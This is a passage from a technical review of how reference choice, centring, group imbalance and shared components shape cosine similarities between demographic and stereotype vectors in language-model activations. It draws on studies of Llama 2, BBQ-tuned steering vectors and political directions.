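The average is −0.33 in every row, so the arrangements can be distinguished only by which pairs fall above the average and which fall below it. Because of the equality between pairs, a researcher who finds −0.8 for pensioners and nurses and −0.8 for students and farmers doesn't have two independent findings.

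Abrahao likewise recommends looking at how widely the pairwise cosines vary and how they depart from the average. When this stricter test was applied to word categories in 14 language models, the angles showed no pattern beyond what shuffled category labels produced. These categories are clusters of words, not groups of people, but the result is a useful warning that a pattern in the cosines also needs a comparison.

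As the number of groups grows, the forced average shrinks towards zero and each pair's cosine is less constrained. With 50 groups the average is −0.02, so a single cosine of −0.4 stands out, although the researcher can pick the most negative of 1,225 pairs.

### Unequal group sizes

Researchers often subtract the average over all texts rather than the average of the group means. When most of the texts concern one group, the average over all texts is closer to that group's mean, which changes the baselines.

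Take three groups whose means are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so that no two are related. Let the first group supply 90% of the texts and the other two 5% each. The average over all texts is (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), which gives these centred vectors:

| Group | Share of texts | Centred vector | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 90% | (0.10, −0.05, −0.05) | 0.12 |
| First minority | 5% | (−0.90, 0.95, −0.05) | 1.31 |
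| Second minority | 5% | (−0.90, −0.05, 0.95) | 1.31 |

The majority has a cosine of −0.84 with each minority, and the minorities have a cosine of +0.42 with each other. The three group means were equally far apart and perpendicular to each other, so this pattern comes entirely from the sizes of the groups. Averaging the group means with equal weights would give −0.5 for every pair. A reader could easily mistake the original values for evidence that the model represents the majority as distinct and the two minorities as similar.

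Subtracting an average dominated by one group is almost the same as using that group as the reference. Both minority vectors then contain a large negative share of the majority's original vector, which raises their cosine towards the +0.5 derived earlier for two groups with a common reference. After the subtraction, the majority's own vector is short and points in exactly the opposite direction to the sum of the two minority vectors. As the majority's share approaches 100%, its cosine with each minority approaches −0.87, and the cosine between the two minorities approaches +0.5.

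Comparing each group with all the remaining texts doesn't avoid the problem. If every text counts equally, the resulting vector has the same direction as the group mean minus the mean of all texts, so the cosines are again −0.84 and +0.42.

Abrahao notes that the −1/(k − 1) identity is only approximate when the average is weighted and the groups are unbalanced, with an error that depends on the imbalance. In this example, the average of the three cosines changes only slightly, from −0.5 to −0.42, but the individual values move far in both directions. An average close to −1/(k − 1) therefore does not rule out unequal group sizes as the cause of the pattern.

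The vectors' lengths give a better clue. If the majority vector is a tenth as long as the others, the subtracted average is probably very close to the majority's mean. Real data can show a milder version of this. In all 14 models Abrahao examined, larger categories of words tended to have shorter centred vectors. Abrahao attributes much of this to word frequency, but either cause would violate the simple baselines' assumption that the vectors are equally long.

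### The same artefact in questionnaires and brain scans

Psychologists have the same problem with questionnaires that make people rank statements instead of rating them. Suppose each question offers three statements, about ambition, kindness and caution, and a person's highest-ranked statement gets three points, the next gets two and the last gets one. Everyone's points add up to the same total, so nobody can score high on all three traits. *Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?* calls scores with this fixed total ipsative.

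The average correlation among the k scales of an ipsative test is −1/(k − 1), as *The Motivational Value Systems Questionnaire (MVSQ)* notes, even when the traits are positively correlated in real people. The scores' covariances with any outside measure sum to zero. If ambition scores rise with salary, scores for at least one other trait must fall as salary rises.

This second property also holds for group vectors. After a researcher subtracts the equally weighted average of the groups, their projections onto any direction sum to zero. Suppose the direction represents competence, and every group mean has a positive projection onto it when measured from neutral texts. Unless these projections are all equal, some will be negative after the subtraction. A negative value would then mean "less than the average of these groups", which is easy to misread as "incompetent".

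In brain imaging, the corresponding step is global signal regression, which removes the signal averaged over the whole brain from the signal at each point. A prominent 2005 study reported that activity in two large brain networks rises and falls in opposition, but did not address whether this step had affected the result. Murphy, Birn and colleagues (2008), in *The impact of global signal regression on resting state correlations*, asked whether the step itself introduces such networks and showed that it makes some negative correlations mathematically unavoidable. A second team, led by Michael Fox, confirmed the mathematics but found features of the opposing networks that this effect could not explain.

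*Towards a consensus regarding global signal regression* (Murphy and Fox, 2017), a later joint statement by researchers from the two sides, says that the method forces each person's results to contain both positive and negative values that average to zero, but does not force the negative values to appear in particular places or in the same places in different people. The equivalent for group vectors would be a pair of groups whose similarity falls well below the forced average repeatedly across different models and texts. The paper also compares the problem to recording electrical activity from the scalp, where clinicians measure each electrode against the average of all electrodes, a neighbouring electrode or one attached to the ear. They often look at the same recording in several of these ways, which would also be sensible with group vectors.

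### Centring raw activations

If a researcher doesn't subtract a comparison group's mean, the group vectors start from the model's own origin, which is arbitrary. In many models, the activations all lie to one side of that origin, so they tend to point in similar directions. This tendency, called anisotropy, makes the cosines between raw group means large and positive.

Suppose the neutral mean in the three-group example is at a distance of 10 from the origin, in a direction perpendicular to everything else. The raw means for pensioners and students then have a cosine of (100 + 4)/(100 + 5) = 0.99 if their deviations are unrelated, and 0.98 if the deviations are opposite. The two cases now differ by only about 0.01.

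Real models show the same effect to varying degrees. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) measured the average cosine between pairs of residual-stream activations in four sizes of GPT-2. This average differed from zero in every layer. In the two larger sizes it began low and grew over the first few layers, so raw cosines from different layers aren't directly comparable. *The False Resonance* (2026) found an extreme case in a model that converts speech recordings into vectors representing emotion, where 1,000 random pairs from each of six datasets consistently had cosines between 0.92 and 0.98.

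*Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) shows the size of the correction most clearly. Brzozowski and Chung clustered activations from a middle layer of Pythia-160m, a small open language model. Subtracting the mean activation reduced the average cosine between the cluster centres from 0.362 to 0.002. In a vision model, it reduced the average from 0.298 to −0.001. They compare the raw measurement to looking at a distant galaxy, whose stars may be far apart but all lie in nearly the same direction from Earth.

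The fall from 0.362 shows how much of the apparent similarity came from the common offset. Brzozowski and Chung also take the near-zero result as consistent with centres spread evenly in all directions. That inference is weaker, because any k centred vectors of similar length must have an average cosine of about −1/(k − 1). Their main language-model experiment uses 4,096 centres, which gives about −0.0002. The average would be near zero even if the centres formed a few tight clumps.

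Group vectors are differences, so subtracting the same μ from every activation leaves them unchanged: (a − μ) − (r − μ) = a − r. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) makes this point about its own vectors, each of which is a difference between two means. So even if a study reports that it centred its activations, the cosines between its group vectors depend just as much on the reference it subtracted afterwards.

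The phrase "we centred the activations" can describe two procedures. In one, the researcher subtracts the overall mean and then takes the difference between a group and its reference, which cancels the overall mean. In the other, the researcher subtracts the overall mean and uses what remains as the group vector. The overall mean is then the reference, and every constraint on centred vectors applies. A reader needs to know which procedure the researcher used before interpreting a negative cosine.

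The overall mean also depends on the collection of texts or recordings. *The False Resonance* computes a separate mean for the dataset in each evaluation, so the score for the same two recordings could change if they appeared in a different dataset. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) tracks average text vectors over two months. Subtracting the mean for the whole period reduced the cosine between successive averages from about 0.96 to between 0.36 and 0.39. The paper notes that the April and May data may still lie around slightly different centres, which would keep similarities positive even over long gaps. Similarly, two demographic groups could have a positive cosine after centring because their texts come from the same source, while the other groups' texts come from elsewhere.

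### Opposing and neutral comparators

The sign depends on how the groups are distributed around a reference, but the reference also affects what the group vector represents. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of contrast in *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces*. A bipolar contrast compares opposing values, such as "This film is wonderful" with "This film is awful". A unipolar contrast compares a value with its absence, such as "This film is wonderful" with "This film lasts two hours". Both give a difference in means and differ only in which texts are subtracted. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues point out that the average activation on the neutral texts need not be zero.

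For demographic groups, the choice is less obvious than for film reviews. Young and old might count as opposing values, but nurses, Buddhists and Brazilians have no opposites. Subtracting students from pensioners produces a bipolar vector whether or not the two groups are opposites. If each group is the other's reference, their cosine is always −1, and therefore uninformative. The cosine between unipolar vectors can vary, but they also include everything that separates both groups from the neutral texts.

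Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues study conceptors, which represent a concept by several directions instead of one. A conceptor is a filter that keeps each direction with a strength between 0 and 1, according to how much the activations vary along it. Fitting one requires choosing an origin, and this choice can matter a great deal. In an OLMo model with 7 billion parameters, they fitted a conceptor with 20 directions to negative reviews alone and checked how much of the difference between positive and negative reviews it captured in a new domain. It captured 11% when the origin was the negative reviews' own mean and 50% when the origin was a centre shared with the positive reviews. Subtracting a group's own mean removes the group's position relative to other groups, which is what a group vector records.

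The choice of comparison also affected how well the filters worked. With each kind of contrast, the researchers pushed activations further from the midpoint of the fitting texts, then used a fixed classifier to measure whether positive examples looked more positive and opposite examples looked more opposite. Both did in all 30 conditions with bipolar fitting and 20 directions, but in only 7 with unipolar fitting.

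Another experiment is more directly relevant to group vectors because it changed the comparator while keeping the target and topics fixed. For depression, the target sentences express a symptom, such as "My usual hobbies have lost all their appeal." The comparators describe flourishing, ordinary functioning or the explicit absence of the symptom. For politics, the target is a left-leaning position, and the comparators are a right-leaning position, a neutral description and a statement that the speaker is undecided.

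The researchers computed the difference in means on some topics and checked how much of the corresponding difference it captured on topics they had held out. For a single direction, this score is the squared cosine between the two differences. The results for Llama 3.1-8B were:

| Target | Comparator | Single direction | Conceptor with 10 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | Flourishing | 23% | 67% |
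| Depression | Ordinary functioning | 35% | 68% |
| Depression | Explicit absence | 80% | 84% |
| Left-leaning policy | Right-leaning policy | 14% | 28% |
| Left-leaning policy | Neutral description | 62% | 77% |
| Left-leaning policy | Undecided | 58% | 74% |

Changing the comparator from flourishing to explicit absence raised the typical single-direction cosine between topics from about 0.48 to 0.90. The conceptor's extra directions had added 44 percentage points before the change, but added almost nothing after it. The samples are small, and the 95% intervals for the single-direction scores are wide, at 8% to 55% with flourishing and 63% to 95% with explicit absence. The conceptor's advantage shrank similarly in three of the other four models, but rose slightly in OLMo, from 2.6 to 3.6 points. The political result was more consistent, as the right-leaning comparator gave the lowest single-direction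 score in all five models.

The vector made by subtracting neutral sentences may agree so well across topics because of how the sentences are worded, so this agreement doesn't necessarily make it the better vector. The left-leaning and right-leaning sentences on health insurance both contain "I favor", while the neutral one contains "different proposals are being discussed by the public". Subtracting the neutral sentences therefore leaves a component for stating a preference in the vector for every topic. Subtracting the right-leaning sentences cancels that component and leaves mainly the policy content, which differs from topic to topic. The explicit-absence sentences for depression also share a pattern of wording, since they deny the symptom with phrases such as "have not lost".

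If this explanation is right, the vectors for left-leaning and right-leaning positions would both include a component for stating a preference when measured from the neutral sentences. Their cosine could then be positive even though the policies conflict.

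## What a positive cosine between group vectors can mean

A positive cosine between the vectors for pensioners and students may mean that the model associates similar things with both groups, such as tight budgets and free weekday afternoons. But a positive value can also come from the reference texts, the prompt format, or a component shared by almost all group vectors.

### Five explanations and their predictions

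Subtracting the same third group from both group means is enough to give unrelated groups a cosine of +0.5.

A difference in prompt format between the group texts and the reference texts can raise the cosine. If the texts for pensioners and students begin with "You are a" and the neutral texts don't, both vectors include the effect of assigning a role. Even if the formats match, naming any demographic group may change the activations in a similar way. A shared component of this kind raised the cosine to +0.8 in the example with neutral texts. If a model has learned to answer cautiously about religion or race, some vectors may also include a component for sensitive topics that others lack.

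The remaining possibility is that the model really does associate similar things with the two groups. The explanations differ in what they predict about other vectors:

| Explanation | Other vectors that should have a high cosine with these two | Change that should lower the cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Same reference | Any vector measured from that reference | Giving each group its own reference texts |
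| Same prompt format | Vectors for fruit or furniture in the same format | Rebuilding one vector in another format |
| Any demographic label | Vectors for all other groups | Using reference texts that also name a group |
| Sensitive topic | Vectors for sensitive topics that involve no group | Choosing groups that call for no caution |
| Similar associations | Only vectors for groups with those associations | None of these |

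Several explanations can be true at once, so it is useful to measure how far the cosine falls with each change. Similar associations are the hardest explanation to establish, because the cosine has to stay positive under all of the changes.

### Similar vectors with opposite effects

A shared component can give two vectors a positive cosine even when they have opposite effects. In *Embedding Arithmetic*, Sambandham and Schön (2026) studied CLIP, a text encoder that converts prompts into vectors for an image generator. For ten professions, such as doctor and mechanic, they computed how each prompt's vector changed when they added "male" or "female". The average changes for the two words had a positive cosine. Sambandham and Schön suggest that both changes contain something like "human subject".

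The common part is more likely to be the mention of gender, or just the presence of an extra adjective, than the reference to a person, because "doctor" and "mechanic" already refer to people and the subtraction removes whatever they contribute. A vector for "tired", built in the same way, would help distinguish between gender and the extra adjective. A high cosine between "tired" and "male" would suggest that the extra adjective is responsible.

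Despite the positive cosine, the two vectors pushed the images in opposite directions. Adding the "female" vector to "carpenter" changed the people in the images from men to women at a strength of about 0.75. Adding the "male" vector to "nurse" changed the people in those images from women to men at about 1.5.

The geometry allows this whenever the vectors differ at all. Let m and f be the two vectors, both of length one, with cosine c. Their dot products with the difference m − f are

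m·(m − f) = 1 − c and f·(m − f) = c − 1

With c = 0.8, these are +0.2 and −0.2. The vectors make mostly the same changes but shift gender in opposite directions, as the images show.

Some positive cosines seem more likely to reflect similar associations. *PERSONA* (2026) compares vectors for personality traits and reports +0.751 for calm and dependable, +0.635 for outgoing and careless, and −0.714 for calm and careless. It attributes these values to cultural stereotypes in the training text. A general component for desirable traits could explain the two values involving calm, but it could explain the +0.635 only if the model represents outgoingness as undesirable. A specific association between outgoing and careless is therefore more likely, although outgoing and careless answers might simply share a chatty style.

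### Stereotype vectors in Llama 2

Lu and Rimsky (2024), in *Investigating Bias Representations in Llama 2 Chat via Activation Steering*, made an early comparison between demographic categories in Llama 2 7B, which Meta released in 2023 and has since replaced. They built one stereotype vector each for gender, race and religion, using StereoSet, a dataset of stereotypes, and gender examples that they and GPT-4 had written. They turned each example into a question with two answers, one of which fitted the stereotype, and computed each vector as the difference in means between the two kinds of answer.

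Lu and Rimsky computed the cosines in two versions of the model. The base version was trained only to predict text. Meta trained the chat version further, partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer. In the chat model, the gender and race vectors had a cosine of about 0.8, fairly stable across layers. In the base model, the cosine was clearly lower and tended to fall in later layers. The other two pairs showed the same pattern.

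A cosine of 0.8 is as high as the one Dev and colleagues found between two estimates of a single gender direction. Lu and Rimsky conclude that RLHF makes the model associate different forms of bias more closely. They suggest the model may lose a nuanced understanding of these forms and treat them all as topics to refuse.

Two of the five explanations don't apply here. Each vector uses its own anti-stereotyped answers as the reference, so the baseline is 0 rather than +0.5. Both answers to a question are also about the same group, so the effect of naming a group should largely cancel. The remaining explanations are the answer format, a component for sensitive topics, and similar associations.

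**The answer format.** The letters A and B can enter a stereotype vector if the stereotyped answer has one letter more often than the other. If it is A in a share p of the questions, the vector contains

(2p − 1) × (activation for A − activation for B)

The letter component is zero when p is 0.5. Suppose instead that p is 0.6 for both gender and race, and that the difference between the letters is five times as long as the stereotype component. Each vector then contains a letter component and a stereotype component of equal length. Even if the stereotype components are perpendicular, the cosine is 0.5. Lu and Rimsky don't report how they distributed the letters.

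Balancing the letters would not remove everything the questions have in common. A stereotyped answer is usually the more predictable one, so all three vectors may contain a component for predictable answers. The comparison with the base model doesn't rule out such effects either, because the chat model has learned to answer questions and may be more sensitive to which answer it is given, even though both versions were given similar questions.

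**A component for sensitive topics.** RLHF may have taught the model one reaction to all offensive answers, whether they concern women, an ethnic group or a religion. Suppose each stereotype vector is the sum of this general component, of length g, and a specific component of length h, and that these components are all perpendicular. The cosine between any two vectors is then

g² / (g² + h²)

A cosine of 0.8 requires a general component twice as long as the specific one. If the base model's cosine was 0.4, its general component was about 0.8 times as long as its specific one. Training could therefore have raised the cosine from 0.4 to 0.8 by lengthening the general component, without making the specific components shorter or more alike.

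This weakens the claim that the model lost nuance. A better test would be the length of the gender vector minus the race vector, relative to the typical size of the model's activations, because the subtraction cancels the general component. That length should be smaller in the chat model if training merged the two forms of bias, and about the same if training only added a common reaction.

Models' behaviour makes it plausible that they react to different groups in a common way. *Bias Similarity Measurement* (2024) examines answers to BBQ, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about social groups, many of which don't give enough information to identify the right person. After instruction tuning, models often abstain on these questions, and their answers become very similar. If a model has learned the same response to questions about age, race and religion, its vectors for those groups may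 well share a component.

Two control vectors would help separate the explanations. Both would use the same A/B question format as the stereotype vectors, with each type of answer appearing equally often as A and as B. One would contrast a predictable answer with a surprising one on a harmless subject, such as whether a kitchen contains a kettle or an anchor. The other would contrast an offensive answer with a polite one without involving a social group, such as an insult and a compliment about a neighbour's cooking.

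| Source of the 0.8 between gender and race | Cosine with the kettle vector | Cosine with the insult vector |
|---|---|---|
| Answer format or predictability | High | High |
| Reaction to offensive answers | Low | High |
| Associations specific to stereotypes | Low | Low |

The researcher should repeat this in the base model. If RLHF created the common reaction, the insult vector's cosines with the stereotype vectors should be higher in the chat model. But the base model's vectors may also be noisier, because it has had less training on questions, and noise pulls cosines towards zero.

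### Refusals in the opposite direction

Lu and Rimsky also compared the stereotype vectors with a vector for refusing to answer. All three had negative cosines with it in the middle and late layers, with the gender vector's closest to zero. Lu and Rimsky found this intuitive, since a biased answer and a refusal are in a sense opposites. Because the cosines are negative, adding a stereotype vector would probably make the model refuse less.

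Adding stereotype vectors made the model refuse more often. Before steering, it gave biased completions to gender sentences such as "The woman worked as a" but refused the sentences about race and religion. With the matching stereotype vector added at layer 10, it refused the gender sentences too, calling them offensive. Much larger multiples of the vectors also led to refusals.

The likely reason is that the cosine compares two vectors at one layer, while the steering experiment also measures the vector's effect on later layers. The stereotype vector comes from text in which someone has already given a stereotyped answer instead of refusing, which could explain the negative cosine. Adding this vector to a harmless sentence may cause later layers to detect offensive content and produce a refusal.

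Adding a large enough vector in any direction could also disrupt the model and trigger its standard apology. Adding random vectors of the same length would test for this.

The three negative cosines are also not independent findings, because the stereotype vectors are so similar to each other. If the gender vector has a cosine of −0.5 with the refusal vector and 0.8 with the race vector, the race vector's cosine with the refusal vector must lie between −0.92 and +0.12. It is −0.4 if the part of the race vector orthogonal to the gender vector is also orthogonal to the refusal vector.

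### Nine vectors tuned on BBQ

*Shifting Perspectives* (Siddique, Khalid and colleagues, 2025) compared more categories in newer models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Its nine vectors are named after BBQ's categories, which include age, disability, race, religion and socioeconomic status. The names can mislead, because the vectors don't contrast groups or the stereotyped answers in BBQ.

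Siddique and colleagues started from pairs of prompts that share the same question or task. One prompt in each pair tells the model to be inclusive or accepting, and the other tells it to be bigoted or prejudiced. For each category, they tried 50 combinations of wording, tasks, number of prompts and steering strength, and kept the one that gave the best accuracy on that category's BBQ questions. Some of the tasks concern gender or race, while others are as general as writing a mystery story. The age vector could therefore come from prompts that never mention age.

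With this method, a positive cosine between the age and religion vectors would not be surprising, since both would contrast tolerance with prejudice. In Mistral, the similarities between gender and sexuality and between race and nationality peaked in the middle layers. Siddique and colleagues consider this the most intuitive pattern and steered only in those layers. If the categories in each pair have similar associations, we would expect high values for these pairs, but the search could also have chosen similar tasks or wording for both categories. Using the same wording for all nine vectors and changing only the category in the task would remove this ambiguity.

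The researchers also tested each vector on questions that combine two categories, which they hadn't used for tuning. These are some of Mistral's accuracies, in per cent:

| Vector | Race and gender | Race and socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 55.0 | 55.7 |
| Race | 68.4 | 62.3 |
| Gender | 70.8 | 68.4 |
| Socioeconomic status | 63.5 | 65.6 |
| Disability | 71.7 | 68.2 |
| Nationality | 70.5 | 69.2 |
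| Average of all nine | 64.5 | 68.3 |

All nine vectors improved both scores, which suggests that a general component accounts for much of the improvement. On the questions about race and socioeconomic status, the vectors tuned on race and on socioeconomic status were the two weakest of the nine. On the questions about race and gender, the disability vector was the best. In Qwen, by contrast, the race vector was among the two best on both sets.

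The average of the nine vectors also did better than a category's own vector in eight of the nine categories in Mistral, seven in Llama and four in Qwen. So the part of a vector that is specific to its category seems to have mattered more in Qwen than in the other two models.

This general component doesn't have to represent prejudice. One BBQ question describes the police stopping a car with two men in it and asks who was driving. The right answer is that it's impossible to tell. A vector that makes the model more willing to give that answer would help on questions like this, whichever groups they mention.

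Another result doesn't fit the idea that the vectors simply share a component. In Siddique and colleagues' experiments, one vector computed from all the prompts pooled together lowered Mistral's overall accuracy from 53.6% to 40.5%, while the average of the nine vectors raised it to 69.3%. If the nine vectors differed only by a little noise, both methods should have given similar directions. A change in the vector's sign or an unsuitable steering strength might explain the gap.

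### Later tests in other models

Kim and Han (2026) looked for common directions in five chat models in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*. They described each direction by its cosines with the activations on 300 fixed prompts, which lets directions be compared across models with different numbers of coordinates. Of their ten directions, only those for gender bias and race bias came from BBQ. In a plot of all the directions, these two formed a single mixed cluster.

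Kim and Han also trained a classifier to recognise the ten topics in some models, and it confused gender with race when they tested it on another. In Mistral, it identified every gender question but only 1% of the race questions, and in Phi-4 it identified 3% of the gender questions and 95% of the race questions. It had apparently learned to recognise BBQ questions and then gave nearly all of them in each model the same label. Their shared format of a context, a question and three lettered answers could be enough for the classifier to recognise them.

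Both sides of each contrast come from BBQ, so the format should mostly cancel out of the directions. But Kim and Han's scoring treats "undetermined" as the right answer to every question on the positive side. The directions may therefore share a signal that the question can't be answered, which would make them similar even if gender bias and race bias are not.

The steering results also give little reason to think that the directions represent bias. If they did, adding and subtracting them should have had opposite effects. But at the strongest settings, both raised Mistral's rate of biased answers from 25% to between 32% and 56%. A random vector also raised the rate, to between 31% and 46%.

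Studies of neurons, the individual units inside a layer, also find overlap between categories. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) covers seven kinds of bias and finds that the neurons for gender, nationality and class overlap most with those for the others. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) identifies neurons from questions about one category and uses them to reduce bias in the others. Neurons found with race questions worked well against gender bias, and those found with gender questions worked well against religious bias. The paper concludes that the model's knowledge of bias is in shared representations.

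Transfer of this kind needs to be compared with the effects of random interventions, as *CogBias* (2026) shows for cognitive biases. Directions learned for one family of biases worked almost as well on the others. But the effects of random directions, and of directions perpendicular to the learned ones, were not significantly different from those of the learned directions, so the transfer may only show that disturbing the model changed its answers.

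*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) reports that reducing one bias can make others worse. This is evidence against a single component that controls all biases, because with such a component, reducing any bias should reduce the rest.

Kim and Han, like Siddique and colleagues, used only instruction-tuned models, so neither study repeats Lu and Rimsky's comparison with a base model. Repeating it would not be hard, because *Dialz* (2025), a software toolkit for steering, already builds vectors from StereoSet, with 500 pairs for race, 242 for gender and 78 for religion.

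*The Assistant Axis* (2026) compares base and instruction-tuned versions of a model, but for roles rather than stereotypes. In Gemma 2 27B, the vectors for the same role in the two versions had cosines above 0.99. These vectors probably still contain the offset common to all activations, which would bring any cosine close to 1. The three main directions along which the roles differ agreed less closely between versions, with cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83. Tuning could therefore change the relations between roles more than one would infer from the cosines above 0.99.

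### Removing the shared component

The simplest way to remove a shared component is to subtract the average of all the vectors. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) does this for vectors of personas a model adopts, following the method of *The Assistant Axis*. This subtraction is centring, so it again makes the average cosine between k vectors about −1/(k − 1) when they have similar lengths. It also removes the same amount from every vector, although some may contain more of the shared component than others.

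To isolate one attribute from another, Ma used a projection step that subtracts from each vector the part that lies along w, the direction of the shared component. This removes the shared component even when the vectors contain different amounts of it. If w is the average of the same k vectors, the corrected vectors still sum to zero, because the average of the original vectors lies entirely along w. The researcher can avoid this constraint by estimating w from groups outside the comparison.

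The earlier example with pensioners, students and nurses shows the difference. Suppose the researcher estimates w from 20 other groups, each with the same shared component of length 2 and an unrelated deviation of length 1:

| Treatment | Pensioners and students, unrelated deviations | Pensioners and students, opposite deviations |
|---|---|---|
| None, with the neutral reference | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Subtracting the average of the three groups | −0.5 | −0.8 |
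| Projecting out w from 20 other groups | +0.05 | −0.91 |

After projection, the cosine is near zero for unrelated groups and near −1 for groups with opposite deviations, so it is much easier to interpret. However, the method assumes that w contains only what the researcher wants to remove. If most of the 20 groups were occupations, w would include whatever the model associates with work. Removing w could then make students and pensioners look more alike or less alike than they are in the model.

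*The Assistant Axis* shows another limit of subtracting the average role. After this step, the roles still differ most along a direction that has the model's default Assistant persona at one end. A ghost and a pirate might still have a positive cosine because both lie far from the Assistant.

Removing such a direction as well could remove part of how the model represents identity. Suppose the component for sensitive topics has length 3 in the vector for one religious group and length 1 in the vector for another. Projecting out the direction reduces both to zero, so the analysis no longer shows the difference. That difference may matter most to users, because it could determine which group the model will discuss. Lu and Rimsky's chat model showed such a difference between topics, answering the sentences about gender but refusing those about race and religion.

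Removing the component from a running model can also make the model less useful. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) works with models that process images and text. It trains a classifier to predict a sensitive attribute, removes the directions the classifier relies on, and repeats the process because the information is spread over several correlated directions. In practice it often removes only a limited number of directions to keep the model useful.

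A researcher comparing groups can report both the cosine after removing the shared component and how much of that component each group's vector contained. For the two religious groups above, those amounts would be 3 and 1.

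## What a negative cosine between group vectors can mean

Two groups whose vectors have a negative cosine may be opposites in one of several senses. They may be towards the two ends of a scale, like left-wing and right-wing politicians, with moderates in between. They may exclude each other without being the ends of a scale, like mammals and birds. They may differ from the average in opposite directions on some attribute, as pensioners and students do on age, even though age isn't what makes someone a student. Their names may also have opposite meanings in another context, as "black" and "white" do as words for colours, and this can matter even in texts where the words refer to people. Finally, unrelated groups can have a negative cosine because of how the vectors were constructed, for example by subtracting the average of all the groups.

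### Telling the five apart

Each source leads to different expectations about a third group and about a text that mentions both groups:

| Source of the negative value | A third group | A text that mentions both groups |
|---|---|---|
| Poles of a graded axis | Can lie anywhere along the axis, with moderates near the middle | Lies near the middle, because the two contributions cancel |
| Mutually exclusive categories | Also has a negative cosine with both, if the centre of the categories is the reference | Lies between the two groups and away from the third |
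| Opposite deviations on a trait | Sides with whichever group it resembles on that trait | Depends on the trait in the people mentioned |
| Opposite words | Is unaffected, unless its name has an opposite too | Depends on the phrase ("black and white" may suggest a photograph) |
| The construction | Gives similar values even if it is unrelated to both | Has no particular position |

A graded axis and a difference in some other trait are easy to confuse, because both put the two groups on opposite sides of the reference. A researcher can tell them apart by matching the groups on that trait. In a simple example, each group has one coordinate for age, relative to the average adult, and one coordinate of its own. The reference is the average adult at (0, 0, 0), pensioners are at (1, 1, 0) and students are at (−1, 0, 1), so the cosine between the two groups is −0.5. If all the texts about students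 concern 70-year-olds who have enrolled on a degree, the students move to (1, 0, 1) and the cosine becomes +0.5. If the reference texts also concern 70-year-olds, the cosine becomes 0.

The negative value came entirely from age, and the students were still students after the groups were matched on age. The same test isn't possible for left-wing and right-wing politicians, because matching them on political position would remove what defines them.

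### Political poles

Sentiment is the simplest example of a graded axis. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* reports that a single direction mostly captures it, with positive text at one end and negative text at the other.

For groups of people, the best evidence concerns politics. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) prompted three 7-billion-parameter chat models from 2023 for a statement by each of 552 US politicians. They recorded the outputs of the attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. For each head, they fitted a weighted sum of its outputs to predict the politicians' DW-NOMINATE scores, which summarise voting records on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). In each model, the best head's predictions for politicians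 outside the fitting data had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with their actual scores. Nonlinear predictors did no better overall.

Much of that correlation could come from party membership alone. If the two parties are equally large and their scores don't overlap, ranking politicians by party, and at random within each party, would give a rank correlation of 0.75. Reaching 0.85 would then require a rank correlation of about 0.4 within each party. The models therefore seem to represent a scale and not just two groups, but they order politicians within a party much less accurately than they order the full set.

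Results for US news outlets provide further support. The weighted sums that Kim and colleagues had fitted to politicians, averaged over 32 heads, also ranked the outlets by political slant, with a correlation of 0.80 in Llama 2.

These directions come from regression on attention heads, so they don't give the cosine between a vector for Democrats and one for Republicans. That cosine also depends on where the reference lies on the axis, which can be hard to establish. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) studies Llama 3.1 8B using a partisan direction from a companion study, *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026). The direction comes from a logistic probe trained on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. At layer 18, the average projection was −0.086 for Democrats' tweets and +0.080 for Republicans', so zero was almost halfway between the parties.

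Tam then computed projections for 84 unfinished sentences, from "Abortion access in America should be..." to one about cooking a steak. The chat model completed all of them neutrally, yet their average projection was +0.169, further to the Republican side than the average Republican tweet. Tam doesn't take this as a sign of right-wing views, and attributes 0.114 of the 0.169 to a constant that reflects the average position of the congressional tweets. But that average should lie between the two parties' averages, −0.086 and +0.080, so the two sets of projections may not be measured from the same zero point.

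This uncertainty would matter to a researcher who used the 84 prompts as neutral texts. If the projections share a zero, Democrats are at −0.255 and Republicans at −0.089 relative to the prompts. Both parties are then on the same side of the prompts, so the partisan direction raises the cosine between their vectors. If the average tweet is really at 0.114, the prompts are only 0.055 above it, which puts them between the parties, and the partisan direction lowers the cosine even though the parties are the same distance apart.

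Tam also compared the chat model with the base model, which had no preference training. The projections of the 84 prompts spanned 1.75 in the base model and 0.40 in the chat model. Tam concludes that preference training compressed the partisan signal without removing the direction. The direction is clearly present after training, because the probe separates the parties' tweets well in the chat model. The compression is less certain because the probe was never fitted to the base model, and Tam warns against interpreting that model's scores as partisan.

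If preference training shortened both parties' vectors by the same factor, the cosine between them would stay the same, even though the model's answers changed a great deal. The base model completed the sentence about abortion with "a right, not a privilege", while the chat model called abortion a complex and sensitive topic and listed arguments. A negative cosine could therefore remain after training that made the answers balanced.

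A single political axis can also mix up different concepts, as Hu, Yang and colleagues warn in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*. Libertarians, for instance, tend to agree with the right about taxes and with the left about drugs, so they could fall near the middle of the axis without being moderates.

Even a plain rating scale may need more than one dimension. In *The Geometry of Integration in Text Classification RNNs*, Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) trained small recurrent networks to predict the number of stars in a review. Recurrent networks are an older design that reads text one word at a time. The networks' internal states filled a plane instead of a line, with one dimension roughly separating good from bad and the other strong from mild. One-star and five-star reviews are opposite in sentiment but similar in strength, so their vectors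 share a strength component when measured from a mild review. Vectors for the far left and the far right might have a positive cosine for the same reason.

### Exclusive categories as corners

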